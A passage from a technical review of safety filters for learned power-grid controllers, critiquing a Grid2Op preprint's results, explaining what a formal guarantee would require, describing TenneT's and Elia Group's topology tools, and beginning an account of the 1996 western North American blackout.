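| Response to a veto | Search a short list for the safe action closest to the proposal | Do nothing |

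The search applies only actions that have passed the check, although the formula does not define what to do when none passes. Under the rule in the appendix, by contrast, the controller does nothing after a veto, even if doing nothing would fail the check. The appendix describes the implementation, so it is probably the better guide to what produced the results.

Under the action list in the appendix, the controller's only remedy is to disconnect a line. It cannot reconnect lines or change the output of a power station.

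### Outages on the small grid

Malik tested the controllers on the 14-substation grid, first in normal conditions and then with a forced line outage in each episode. He capped episodes at 200 steps. Peak loading is the highest loading of any line during an episode, averaged over the episodes.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived, of 200 | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
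| Normal, 30 episodes | Plain policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not reported |
| Normal, 30 episodes | Policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Normal, 30 episodes | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Outage, 20 episodes | Plain policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Outage, 20 episodes | Policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Outage, 20 episodes | Full system | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

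The filter raised the plain policy's average survival after an outage from about four hours of simulated time to about thirteen, and it also helped in normal conditions. It blocked roughly one action in seven during the outage test, so the policy must have proposed many actions that would have overloaded a line.

However, the filtered policy's peak loading averaged 1.14, so at least one episode reached 1.14 or higher. The filter therefore did not keep every loading below 0.98, or even below 1. The episodes could continue because Grid2Op tolerates short overloads.

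A forced outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and no filter can block an outage. But this probably explains only part of the excess. According to the preprint, all variants faced identical conditions, and the full system's average peak was only 0.85. If that system could remedy overloads only by disconnecting more lines, most of the outages cannot have caused overloads by themselves.

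A more likely cause is a series of actions that each pass the check. Suppose the three parallel lines from the earlier examples, each with a limit of 130 MW, carry 120 MW in total at night. A controller opens one line, which raises the loading of the other two from 0.31 to 0.46. It then opens a second line, which raises the loading of the last one to 0.92, still below the threshold. In the morning the transfer rises to 150 MW, and the loading of the last line reaches 1.15. Opening that line would cut the connection, so the filter blocks it. Doing nothing leaves the overload in place until protection trips the line. With all three lines in service, the morning loading of each would have been 0.38.

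The filter can also block an action that would help. If the highest loading is 1.30 and an action would reduce it to 1.05, the check rejects the action because 1.05 is above the threshold. The do-nothing fallback then leaves the loading at 1.30. A better rule would apply the least bad action whenever no action passes.

The full system survived all 200 steps in every outage episode, but the filter contributed little to this. It averaged 0.25 vetoes per episode over 20 episodes, or five in total, so at least 15 episodes had none. In those episodes the policy would have taken the same actions without the filter. The survival is mostly due to whatever distinguishes this policy from the plain one, and the outage results don't include the same policy without the filter.

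The policy may have learned to do almost nothing. Malik did not test a controller that never acts, but van der Sar and colleagues tested one on Grid2Op's current 14-substation grid. Without an opponent, it survived about 1,700 steps on average, more than eight times the length of Malik's episodes. An average can hide some early failures, but this one suggests that the plain policy, which averaged 164 steps in normal conditions, may have done more harm than good. In that case, the filter mainly stopped a poor policy from disconnecting lines. Twenty episodes are also too few to rule out a substantial failure rate for the full system.

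### Transfer to an unseen grid

Malik then ran the controllers, without retraining them, on the grid from the 2021 competition. The preprint describes this grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another. Grid2Op's *Available environments* lists it with 36 substations and 59 lines, and describes it as part of a larger grid with 118 substations, which may explain the preprint's figure of 118.

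| Controller | Steps survived, of 200 | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy without filter | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical policy without filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

All four variants survived all 200 steps, which is 16 hours and 40 minutes, or about a tenth of a competition week. Survival over such a short period cannot show what the filter adds, because the controllers without it survived too. The preprint's discussion lists this grid among those where flat policies failed under stress, which contradicts the results.

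Peak loading is slightly more informative. The filter lowered it from 0.98 to 0.87 for the hierarchical policy, which is the best evidence for the filter on this grid. But the flat policy had a peak loading of 0.88 without any filter. The preprint does not report how much peak loading varied between episodes, and it averages over only five episodes unless it states otherwise, so the 0.01 difference is not evidence that the filtered policy does better.

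The preprint also does not make clear what the four variants are. In the main text, a hierarchical policy chooses goals for a lower layer to carry out. In the appendix, that lower layer is the filter itself. A hierarchical policy without the filter should therefore be the same as a flat one, yet their peak loadings differ by 0.10. The preprint describes the filter-only variant in one place as a flat policy with the filter, and in another as random actions with the filter. If the actions were random, the variant's survival mainly shows how easy the test was.

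Malik also does not explain how he matched the network's inputs and outputs when he moved the policy between grids. An ordinary network has fixed numbers of both, but the observation and the number of actions grow with the grid. With one output for doing nothing and one for disconnecting each line, the network needs 21 outputs on the small grid and 60 on the large one.

Only the policy had to generalise to the new grid, because the filter's forward simulation used that grid's data. The full system had 12.4 vetoes per episode there, compared with 0.25 in the outage test on the small grid, so the policy apparently proposed unsafe actions far more often on the new grid.

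#### A neural solver on unseen networks

Researchers working on a different task, calculating the state of a grid, have found transfer between grids difficult. In 2026, Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* presented GENCO, a neural network that IBM Research developed with Hydro-Québec and other partners to do this faster than conventional power-flow software. The announcement acknowledges that performance on entirely unseen networks without retraining "remains an open challenge".

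The technical paper, *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026), reports how the network performed on grids it had not seen after training on a 118-bus grid. It measures the imbalance between the power flowing into and out of each bus in the network's predictions, which would be zero in an exact solution. With all lines in service, the average imbalance was 0.27 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit that covers active and reactive power together) on the training grid, 49 MVA on an unseen 57-bus grid and 870 MVA on an unseen 500-bus grid. On the 57-bus grid, the error was about as large as the average power entering or leaving a bus. The competing neural solvers did worse on both unseen grids.

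These results do not refute Malik's claim, because a solver and a controller have different tasks. A solver has to produce an accurate voltage for every bus, which anyone can check against the power-flow equations, while a controller only has to pick an acceptable action. When the grid is in no danger, doing nothing is acceptable, so a policy that has learned nothing useful about the new grid can still get a perfect result.

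The GENCO test revealed a failure to transfer. A test that could reveal such a failure in a controller would use episodes in which doing nothing leads to a blackout. Researchers could run the transferred policy, an untrained network and a policy trained on the large grid, all with the same filter. If the transferred policy did no better than the untrained network, the filter would account for all of the transferred policy's performance.

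### What would turn the filter into a guarantee

A filter guarantees safety only under conditions that someone has to establish for the real grid. It needs a bound on model error, a bound on disturbances, a safe action from every permitted state, and a fallback that reliably finds and carries out such an action. The two bounds justify a claim about the next step, and the safe action and fallback extend that claim to all later steps.

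#### A bound on model error

Suppose the filter predicts a loading of 0.97 and accepts the action, but the real loading is 5 per cent higher. The line is then overloaded, at 0.97 × 1.05 = 1.02. In general, if the real loading can exceed the prediction by at most a fraction ε, the filter has to reject every action with a predicted loading above 1/(1 + ε), which is 0.95 for an error of 5 per cent. A threshold of 1.0 allows for no error, and the threshold of 0.98 in Malik's appendix allows for errors of up to 2 per cent.

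This condition is easy to meet in the simulator, because the forward simulation normally uses the same equations and grid data as the environment, and Malik used Grid2Op's noise-free observations. On a real grid, an operator would have to find ε by comparing predictions with measurements, and the bound would have to cover the worst case in every permitted state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make a predictive safety filter fail.

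Malik notes that real deployment would require fast and reliable surrogate models or conservative approximations. A neural solver would be a natural candidate, but average accuracy is not enough for a filter. On the grid used for training, GENCO's mean error was below 1 per cent of the average power at a bus. Puech and colleagues report that the largest errors of every neural solver they tested, including GENCO, often exceeded several times that average power. They did not determine how many cases had errors this large. GENCO's developers recommend checking its results for imbalances and sending suspect cases to a conventional solver, which would also be a sensible rule for a filter.

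#### A bound on disturbances after the check

Demand, wind and sunshine change between checks, and lines can trip. A margin can absorb the small changes. If these changes can raise a loading by up to 3 per cent and the model error is up to 5 per cent, the threshold falls to 1/(1.05 × 1.03), or about 0.92. Each margin leaves some of the grid's capacity unused.

The effects of outages are too large for a margin of this kind. When one of three identical parallel lines fails, the loading of the other two rises by half, so the threshold would have to be 0.67 before any allowance for model error. Applying that threshold to every line would waste capacity wherever an outage has a smaller effect. A better approach is to simulate each outage on an agreed list, as the N-1 controller of de Jong and colleagues does. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* includes one example that tests each action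 with demand up to 10 per cent higher and another that tests it with selected lines disconnected, but Malik's filter performs neither test.

Large operators already run calculations of this kind for the current state of the grid. MISO, which serves 15 US states and Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 contingencies every few minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab. A filter would have to repeat the calculation for both the proposed action and the fallback. Detailed AC calculations are too slow to run for every case at this scale, so the industry uses the DC approximation, which adds its own model error.

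The guarantee covers only the events on the list. If the list includes only single outages, the guarantee does not cover a storm that takes out two lines at once.

#### A safe action from every permitted state

The first two conditions keep the grid within its limits for one step. They do not prevent what happened in the example with the lines opened at night, where every action passed but the controller ended up with no safe choice. To prevent this, the filter has to keep the grid inside a control-invariant set. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines a safe version of such a set as one in which every state is safe and has at least one available action that leads to another state in the set.

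On a real grid this has to hold despite disturbances. Let W be the set of disturbances the guarantee covers, U the set of available actions, and C the set of permitted states, which all lie within the grid's limits. C is control-invariant if, for every state x in C, there is an action u in U that keeps the next state, f(x, u, w), in C for every w in W. The filter accepts an action only if the next state is in C for every w in W. If the grid starts in C, it is still in C after one step, so a safe action is available again, and the same holds at every later step.

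Malik's check tests whether the next state is within the line limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) states that a controller generally cannot keep a system within its limits forever from every state that satisfies them. The largest control-invariant subset of those states, called the viability kernel, is usually smaller than the full set.

The three parallel lines show how much smaller it can be. Suppose only the controller can change the transfer, any one line may fail, and no second failure follows. Under Grid2Op's default rule, protection trips a line on its third consecutive overloaded step.

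- The one-step check accepts transfers of up to 382 MW, with each line at a loading of 0.98.
- If the controller can only disconnect lines, the permitted states end at 260 MW. After a failure at any higher transfer, the remaining lines stay overloaded until they trip.
- If the controller can also lower the transfer by 20 MW per step through redispatch, they extend to 300 MW. After a failure, the loading of the two remaining lines is 1.15, then 1.08, then 1.00, so neither trips.

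In the third case, two overloaded steps count as acceptable, as they do in the simulator. An operator who allows no overload would have to stay within the N-1 limit of 260 MW. The available actions therefore determine which states are safe, and a controller that can only disconnect lines has to run this grid much more cautiously than one that can redispatch.

A grid with hundreds of lines and many possible connections has too many permitted states to list. Control engineers can instead use certificates, which are functions whose proved properties imply that the modelled system stays in a safe set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) gives another method, a filter that approves an action only after finding a plan of further actions that ends in a terminal set where a safe controller is already known. If the filter cannot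 find a new plan at a later step, it follows the rest of the last one.

On a transmission grid, the terminal set might consist of N-1 secure states that the operator knows how to maintain. The filter would approve a line switch only if it had also found a feasible redispatch plan leading to one of those states. The plan would have to work after every outage on the list, which makes it much harder to find than a single good action.

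#### A verified fallback

Even when a safe action exists, the filter may not find it in time, or the equipment may not carry it out. The fallback therefore needs its own proof, covering every permitted state, and its own tests on real breakers and power stations.

Many robots can fall back on slowing down until they reach a safe state. A grid cannot stop, because consumers keep drawing power and the flows keep changing. A controller that does nothing leaves the current connections in place, which may well be right when the grid is in a secure state. But when one of the three lines has failed at 300 MW, doing nothing leads to the other two tripping.

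*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter designed around its fallback, a backup controller for an F-16 jet. The filter hands control from the pilot, human or AI, to the backup controller as the aircraft approaches the boundary of its safe set. The safety theorem assumes that the backup controller can keep the aircraft inside a smaller backup set indefinitely. The rest of the safe set consists of states from which the backup controller can bring the aircraft into the backup set without breaking a limit.

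A grid filter built this way would need reserved generating capacity for redispatch and perhaps, as a last resort, permission to disconnect some consumers. It would also need a procedure for states the guarantee does not cover, such as those after a double outage. Wabersich and Zeilinger propose a recovery method that always has a solution and, unlike doing nothing, steers a system back towards the states where the original filter works.

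*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) meets similar conditions for a smaller problem. It adds a provably safe layer to a controller that schedules generation and storage in a local energy system. To keep the system able to run as an island if it loses its connection to the main grid, the layer calculates which states allow island operation and replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In a case study with measured residential data, the controller never broke a constraint. But the model leaves out reactive power and the power-flow equations, so the proof does not cover the line loadings that matter on a transmission grid.

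### Using a filter without a guarantee

A filter can be worth having even if nobody can prove all four conditions. One tripled survival after outages in Malik's small-grid test, and simulation checks turned an optimisation program that mostly failed on its own into a useful part of Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller. Researchers can measure how much such a filter lowers the failure rate, and the result is evidence about the policies, grid and disturbances they tested.

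Malik acknowledges several of the limits in the preprint, namely the dependence on one-step simulations, the fixed set of actions, the simple networks, and the restriction to a single controller. He suggests looking several steps ahead, particularly to catch delayed overloads, and allowing for uncertainty in the predictions. He also calls trials in more detailed simulators or with human operators a critical step towards deployment. These proposals are sensible, but they do not fit the claim that the filter already enforces safety regardless of the policy.

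In a control room, a human operator could serve as the fallback. The filter would pass acceptable actions and refer the rest to the operator, who may know remedies missing from the action list. The number of vetoes would then determine the operator's workload. The filtered policy in the outage test had nearly two vetoes per hour of simulated time, and the full system on the larger grid had about one every 80 minutes. Relaxing the check would reduce the number of vetoes but let more unsafe actions through. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) therefore compares three filter designs by how rarely each intervenes while keeping its safety guarantee. For a grid, such a comparison would need an accurate model of the operator's network, including its protection settings and neighbours.

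## What grid operators found when they tried such tools on their own networks

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, and Elia Group, the parent of the Belgian operator Elia and the German operator 50Hertz, have both built software that looks for useful topology actions on their own networks. Both tools propose actions and leave the switching to people. Neither relies on a learned policy. Much of the work went into problems that Grid2Op's users never face, such as assembling a consistent model of the grid and finding plans that operators can understand in time.

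### TenneT's GridOptions

TenneT developed its tool, GridOptions, for part of the 110 kV grid in the northern provinces of Groningen and Drenthe. Cheap land there has attracted many solar parks, and the lines have little spare capacity. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version in *GridOptions Tool*, a 2024 paper for the power engineers' association CIGRE. They count nine substations that the tool can reconfigure, but de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova count eight in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

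Operators use the results in the evening, when they check whether the next day's forecast generation and demand would overload the grid. The tool may take about an hour to produce strategies, each giving a topology for every time step of the day.

It first lists the topologies with at most three open busbar couplers, the switches that join two busbars in a substation. It discards any in which a single outage would cut off part of the grid. For the rest, it uses the DC approximation to calculate line flows with everything in service and after each outage on a list. It keeps the topologies that stay within the limits for long stretches of the day.

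The tool next solves a shortest-path problem. Each topology at each time step is a point, and each move to the next time step carries a penalty that depends on line loading and the amount of switching. The path through the day with the lowest total penalty is a strategy. Repeating the calculation with different weights produces strategies that favour low loading, few switching operations or something in between. The tool then selects 20 to 30 varied strategies and checks them with AC power flow in PowerFactory, the commercial software that TenneT already uses in its operations.

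The operator compares the strategies on a dashboard, alongside the default of leaving every coupler closed, and chooses one of these options. Viebahn and colleagues note that the operator may have information that the calculation lacked.

The developers report that fairly simple strategies can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. Congested hours and redispatch costs would not necessarily fall by the same percentage. A line loaded to 1.15 times its limit needs a 13 per cent reduction to get back to the limit, so a 10 per cent reduction would leave it overloaded. The 10 to 20 per cent figure is the developers' own, and they left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

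The first deployment was simpler than the full design. Running the search every day took too long, and a new set of strategies each evening would have overwhelmed the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist of strategies instead, and each day the tool tested only these against the new forecast. The search ran separately on historical days, and TenneT planned to update the list perhaps once a month, after going through new candidates with the operators.

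### How TenneT's task differs from the competitions

In September 2023, TU Delft held a session on its own edition of L2RPN, with speakers from both operators. In TU Delft's slides, *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), TenneT's Davide Barbieri compares GridOptions with the competition task and describes the tool as "meant to aid not automate".

TenneT's grid model changes constantly, whereas a competition controller is trained and evaluated on the same grid. GridOptions can cope with these changes because it calculates everything from the current model, but a learned policy may have to operate on a network it was never trained on.

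De Jong and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on Grid2Op's older 14-substation grid. They trained neural networks to imitate controllers that search for actions by simulation, using the full grid and versions with one of six lines out of service. They then tested the networks with one of two other lines out. Graph neural networks, which process the grid as a set of connected objects, performed better under the unfamiliar outages than ordinary networks, which take all the data as one fixed list. This suggests that the type of neural network matters, but one missing line is a small change compared with a new substation or a month of maintenance work.

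TenneT also needs a plan for the whole day, with time steps longer than the competition's five minutes. Operators want this plan to involve few switching operations, preferably only of busbar couplers, which they can operate remotely. They want several options, each of which they can understand and trust.

Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, use real data to show how these wishes conflict. Their study, co-authored by TenneT, covers part of the Dutch grid on one very congested day. With all couplers closed, the highest line loading after the worst single outage was at least 100 per cent in every hour and reached 144 per cent. They searched for plans with the best trade-offs between this loading, the number of couplers open at once, the number of topology changes, and the hours spent away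 from the normal topology.

An exact algorithm found a plan that kept the loading to about 80 per cent all day, with up to three couplers open and five topology changes. Other plans kept it below 100 per cent with a single change, or with no more than two couplers open. But every plan that removed the overloads kept the grid out of its normal topology for all 24 hours, whereas operators normally try to return to that topology quickly.

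The algorithm found almost 164 million optimal plans, but these represented only 83 different trade-offs among the four criteria. Someone still has to decide which of the many equivalent plans to show the operator. Plans with the same trade-off may differ in ways the criteria do not measure, such as which substations they involve.

Groeneveld and colleagues compared these results with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of plans through random changes and selection. They gave it 30 minutes and 15 random starts in each setting, but it found no plan without overloads. Planners who had only the evolutionary algorithm might have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid for redispatch. Missing the better plans would not have made the grid less safe, provided enough redispatch was available.

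However, the algorithm's solutions are exact only for its model, which used the DC approximation, treated the forecasts as certain, and chose from topologies calculated in advance. Groeneveld and colleagues state that a loading below 100 per cent in this model does not by itself show that a plan would satisfy the AC equations, keep voltages secure, remain dynamically stable or respect the protection settings.

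### GridOptions in the control room

Koster (2025) observed the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next in a TenneT control room for the 110 and 150 kV grid. The resulting master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, gives an outside view, although Koster had TenneT's support and a mentor there. Operators consulted GridOptions to compare its recommendations with their own judgement. Koster describes the program as still in early development. The operators made the final decisions and initiated the switching themselves, and even routine operations had to be coordinated with any staff working at the substation.

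In one incident, an operator saw a line's loading rise to 110 per cent and checked the forecast, which showed no congestion. When the loading reached 120 per cent, the operator worked out two ways to reroute the power, tested both in the control-room software, and found neither good enough. A plan made the evening before is little help in such a case because it relies on the forecast that missed the problem. New forecasts came only every one to three hours, and operators spent much of their time finding out why the forecasts differed from live data.

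Redispatch on TenneT's grid is also slower than in Grid2Op, where a change in output begins within the same step. TenneT's operators have to contact producers and wait for their answers. Outside an emergency, a producer can refuse, and operators then have to arrange a paid reduction. A controller that relies on immediate redispatch to keep the grid running through an outage would need a different arrangement with producers.

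According to Koster, operators sometimes let the calculated loading after an outage reach 100 to 120 per cent for a while, knowing that certain failures would then cause an overload. They take into account that overhead lines cool better than underground cables. They may also isolate a pocket of the grid to relieve an overload, although this reduces redundancy. A controller would therefore be compared with human operators who sometimes deliberately depart from N-1 security for a time. Eight hours of observation is too little to establish how often this happens, or how often GridOptions changes a decision.

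### Elia Group's attempt to move from L2RPN to its own grid

At the Delft session, Elia Group's Christian Merz gave a talk on moving from L2RPN to the real grid. The group had run a first project on topology optimisation from 2020 to 2022 and started a second in 2023, this time with reinforcement learning and a faster power-flow solver. Merz named three obstacles: showing the business what reinforcement learning could achieve, getting the real grid into a training environment, and speeding up the power-flow calculations.

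Merz called Grid2Op a great starting point for demonstrations but difficult to adapt to Elia Group's grids. Errors and inconsistencies in the data made it hard to set up an environment. At the same event, the competition's winners scored 58.98 out of 100 on a 118-bus grid. They had received a clean, complete and consistent model of that grid, so their score does not show whether their methods would work on a grid with the data problems Merz described.

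#### From measurements to the state of the grid

In its basic form, state estimation, which control rooms use to reconcile contradictory measurements, looks for the state x that minimises

Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

where z_i is the reading of meter i, h_i(x) is what that meter would show if the grid were in state x, and σ_i is the typical error of the meter. Readings from accurate meters therefore count for more.

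Suppose the meters on the three identical lines from the earlier sections read 98, 103 and 99 MW, while a meter for the total reads 306 MW. The three line readings add up to 300 MW, so the four readings cannot all be right. If all the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is 101.5 MW per line.

A wrong switch position does more harm than small errors like these, because it changes the function h. Suppose the third line is open but the model shows it as closed, and the only working meter reads a total of 300 MW. The estimator then assigns 100 MW to each line, a loading of 0.77, when the two closed lines actually carry 150 MW each, a loading of 1.15. The N-1 calculation predicts a loading of 1.15 if one of those two lines fails, but the other would carry all 300 MW, a loading of 2.31.

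If each line had a working meter, readings of 150, 150 and 0 MW would expose the mistake. State estimators can detect such mismatches only where there are enough measurements. A safety filter that simulates actions from the estimated state cannot correct an error the estimator missed.

State estimation describes the present, but GridOptions and Elia Group's tool work on a forecast, so their input also contains errors in predicted demand, wind and sunshine. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data are usually flawed for this reason and suggest checking strategies afterwards against snapshots of the real grid.

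#### A model with every switch

Network models differ in how much substation detail they include. A bus-branch model contains only electrical nodes and the lines between them, which is enough to calculate power flows but leaves out the switches that connect lines at a node. A node-breaker model contains every busbar, breaker and disconnector (a switch that engineers normally do not open under load), so engineers can also use it to work out the switching steps from one configuration to another.

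The number of configurations grows quickly even in the simpler model. At a substation with two busbars, ten connections can be divided between them in up to 2⁹, or 512, electrically different ways. Some of these may be impossible with the existing switches. Others require someone to travel to the substation. The GridOptions dashboard marks the elements that operators cannot switch remotely.

Grid2Op usually treats a change to the grid as a single step. On a real grid, the same change requires a sequence of switching operations, and each intermediate state must also be safe.

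The detailed model also matters for outages, because a busbar fault disconnects everything attached to that busbar. Moving a line to another busbar therefore changes what a single fault can disconnect. TenneT required GridOptions to include busbar outages in its N-1 calculations. A controller tested only against the loss of single lines could propose a configuration that handles line faults well but worsens the effects of a busbar fault.

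### What Elia Group built next

Slow calculations were the easiest of Elia Group's obstacles to solve with engineering. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included TenneT, describes a solver that runs on graphics processors. When a line opens or a substation splits, the solver updates the existing solution instead of solving the whole system again.

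The solver became part of ToOp, a topology optimiser. Inspenet's *50Hertz presents its ToOp software as open source* reports that 50Hertz has released it for anyone to use. The 2023 plan had included training reinforcement learning agents, but ToOp uses a genetic algorithm, which Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) describe in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. The algorithm randomly changes and recombines configurations and keeps the best. It also keeps the best solution for each amount of switching, so planners can choose between cautious and more drastic changes.

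ToOp first imports the grid model and lists the switching actions the equipment allows. It then searches with the DC approximation, evaluating tens of thousands of configurations per second, and checks some of the best with a full AC calculation of the listed outages. The AC check starts with the 20 outages that looked worst in the DC calculation, to reject bad candidates quickly.

The larger of two test cases, both based on European operators' planning data, has 1,526 branches, 752 outage cases and 67 substations that ToOp can reconfigure. With changes at up to three substations and two disconnected lines, there are about 10¹⁹ combinations. The search can examine only several million of them within its three-minute limit, so it is not guaranteed to find the best one. Groeneveld and colleagues' comparison shows that an evolutionary search can miss valuable plans, although their algorithm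 planned a whole day, whereas each of ToOp's test cases covers a single time step.

The three-minute search is part of a tight schedule. Planners in Germany typically have about 45 minutes to find topology actions by hand, and planners in Belgium aim for less than 30, so Westerbeck and colleagues set a limit of 15 minutes for the whole calculation. On the larger grid, importing the model takes seven of those 15 minutes, more than twice as long as the search, partly because the software has to combine more than 50 data files.

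The remaining time is for human review, which has to cover what ToOp leaves out. Westerbeck and colleagues say a topology should be checked for current, voltage, short-circuit levels, dynamic stability and other constraints. They consider all these checks too slow to run automatically and rely on the operators to do further studies where necessary. ToOp's own AC calculation does not cover short circuits or dynamic stability. One of the two operators requires that a new topology not make busbar outages worse, while the tests for the other do not yet include busbar outages.

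On the smaller grid, 133 topologies passed the AC check. A Belgian planner would have about 15 minutes to choose among such candidates and study the favourite. This is enough time to reject a proposal that looks wrong, but probably not to investigate the stability of many alternatives. How much safety human review adds therefore depends on which studies planners run, and on whether they become less careful once they are used to good proposals.

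ToOp's search also penalizes line overloads but does not have to remove them all, because a later planning stage uses redispatch to handle the rest. This is sensible for a planning tool, but an unsupervised controller using the same search would also need that later stage.

Planners at two European operators were evaluating the ToOp software in May 2026. The published tests use historical data, and Westerbeck and colleagues warn that results vary widely between time steps of the same grid. These tests can show that the software handles real network models within the time available, but they do not measure how often planners accept its proposals or how the grid behaves afterwards.

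### Which tools advise and which act

The published descriptions of the European tools all leave the decision to a person.

| Tool | Method | Most recent status described | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (TenneT) | Calculation of all permitted topologies, shortest-path search, AC check | Consulted in the control room, at an early stage of development (2025) | Operators choose a strategy and do the switching |
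| ToOp (Elia Group) | Genetic algorithm, AC check | Under evaluation by planners at two operators (May 2026) | Users review the proposals before exporting them |
| AINETUS (AI4REALNET) | Includes reinforcement learning agents | Integration on a virtual machine at RTE planned for April 2026 | Operators can adopt the suggestions |

According to Elia Group's documentation, ToOp users can export proposed actions to other systems after reviewing them. This export function could one day feed an automatic process, but the documentation doesn't describe one. A demonstration at the 2026 summit of LF Energy (2026), the Linux Foundation's energy branch, extended ToOp's scope by coupling it with a program that optimises redispatch and other adjustments. The organisers call the combination capable of real-time use, but that describes its speed and doesn't specify who would carry out its decisions.

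AINETUS comes closest to bringing the controllers from the Grid2Op literature to an operator. It is the software platform of AI4REALNET, the European project behind the 2026 competition. Its components, listed in Bessa's *AINETUS*, include reinforcement learning agents, a function that predicts when an agent is about to fail, a neural power-flow solver, and an interface for human operators. The project planned to integrate them at RTE in April 2026 and to release further software until March 2027.

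The environment in AINETUS is Grid2Op, and the plan was to use a virtual machine. This step would therefore test whether the components work together on an operator's computers, without giving an agent control of French power lines. Tests with operators on this platform could still show whether people notice bad suggestions, which no competition score measures.

Researchers are still exploring learning for this task. *InnOpTEM* (2026), a German research project that held workshops with planners and control-room staff from all four of the country's transmission operators, developed four ways to include topology in congestion management. One uses several reinforcement learning agents, and the others use mathematical optimisation or heuristics. Viebahn and colleagues also list machine learning as a way to speed up GridOptions. For now, the experience at TenneT and Elia Group is mainly evidence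 about search and optimisation with human review, and provides little evidence of how a learned policy would perform on their grids.

The State Grid company in the Chinese province of Jiangsu tried a learned controller in a control centre for a different task, keeping voltages within limits and reducing transmission losses. In 2020, the developers reported that they had installed a prototype that exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. They assessed it themselves, using a power-flow model to calculate what its actions would do in snapshots of the real grid. These calculations do not establish that anyone carried out the actions or that the measured voltages improved as predicted.

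Even advisory tools are still little used. De Jong and colleagues wrote in 2025 that transmission operators still made minimal use of topology control, and they described GridOptions as a pioneering exception. Many grid devices, such as protection relays and voltage regulators, already act without operator approval, but they follow fixed rules that engineers can test one by one. A topology controller would choose among thousands of configurations of the whole network.

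## Three grid failures that operators' calculations did not foresee

In western North America in 1996, power swings grew until the grid broke apart, although the standard planning model predicted that they would die away. In Germany in 2006, control-room staff joined two busbars to relieve an overloaded line without first calculating the effect, and made the overload worse. In Spain in 2025, rising voltage made power plants disconnect one after another, and the whole Iberian grid collapsed in under 90 seconds. Given correct data, Grid2Op could have predicted the effect of the German switching, but it cannot reproduce the growing swings of 1996 or the chain of disconnections in Spain.

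### Western North America, August 1996

On the afternoon of Saturday 10 August 1996, large amounts of power were flowing from Canada and the Pacific Northwest to California. Some of it flowed over three AC lines, together called the California–Oregon Intertie, and some over a direct-current (DC) line to the Los Angeles area. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt reconstructed what followed. All three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs much of the north-western grid.

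Two 500 kV lines were already out of service. At 15:42, a third, carrying 1,300 MW, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Protection opened it, the power took other routes, and the loading of some lower-voltage lines rose to as much as 1.15. About five minutes later, a relay failure tripped one of these lines, and another sagged into a tree. At about the same time, thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip one by one because of a malfunction in the protection of their exciters, which supply a generator's magnetising current. Power and voltage started to swing. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first generator tripped, protection opened the intertie. The grid broke into four islands, and the failure affected 7.49 million customers.

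#### Damping

Generators in different parts of an AC grid can swing against each other, like weights joined by a spring. Those in the north run slightly fast while those in the south run slightly slow, then the reverse, and the power on the lines between them rises and falls. Small swings approximately follow

Δx(t) = A·e^(σt)·cos(ωt + φ)

where Δx is the deviation of a quantity such as a line flow from its steady value, A is the initial size of the swing, ω is its angular frequency, and φ is its starting phase. The sign of σ determines whether the swing grows or shrinks. Engineers usually express this as the damping ratio, ζ = −σ/√(σ² + ω²). Each swing is exp(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times as large as the one before. With positive damping the swings die away, with zero damping they continue at the same size, and with negative damping they grow until something disconnects.

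The western grid was known for slow swings between north and south, each lasting about four seconds. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of the engineering firm Powertech Labs calculated a damping ratio of 8.1 per cent for these swings in the standard planning model. At that value, each swing is 60 per cent as large as the one before, and less than a tenth of the original swing remains after five swings. In the recordings, damping was near zero at first and fell to −7.62 per cent by the end, when each swing was 1.6 times as large as the one before.

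#### Five changes to the model

The BPA team first simulated the recorded sequence of outages with the standard database, which contained data supplied by the region's utilities. The simulated grid settled down. Its voltages did not decline, the DC line carried constant power, and the frequency fell only 60 per cent as far as it had in reality. The team then made five changes:

- **The DC line.** The standard model had two terminals and simplified controls. The real line had four converters, two at each end. As the AC voltage fell, some of them reached their limits and the line's power began to swing too. The new model includes all four and their controls.
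- **Automatic generation control.** This system raises the output of selected power stations to restore frequency and scheduled exchanges. After the McNary generators tripped, most of the extra power came from plants further up the Columbia River, which put more load on lines that were already stressed. Stability studies normally left this system out.
- **Steam turbines.** In the standard model, large steam plants raised their output as soon as the frequency fell. Many real ones take minutes, so the team removed this response.
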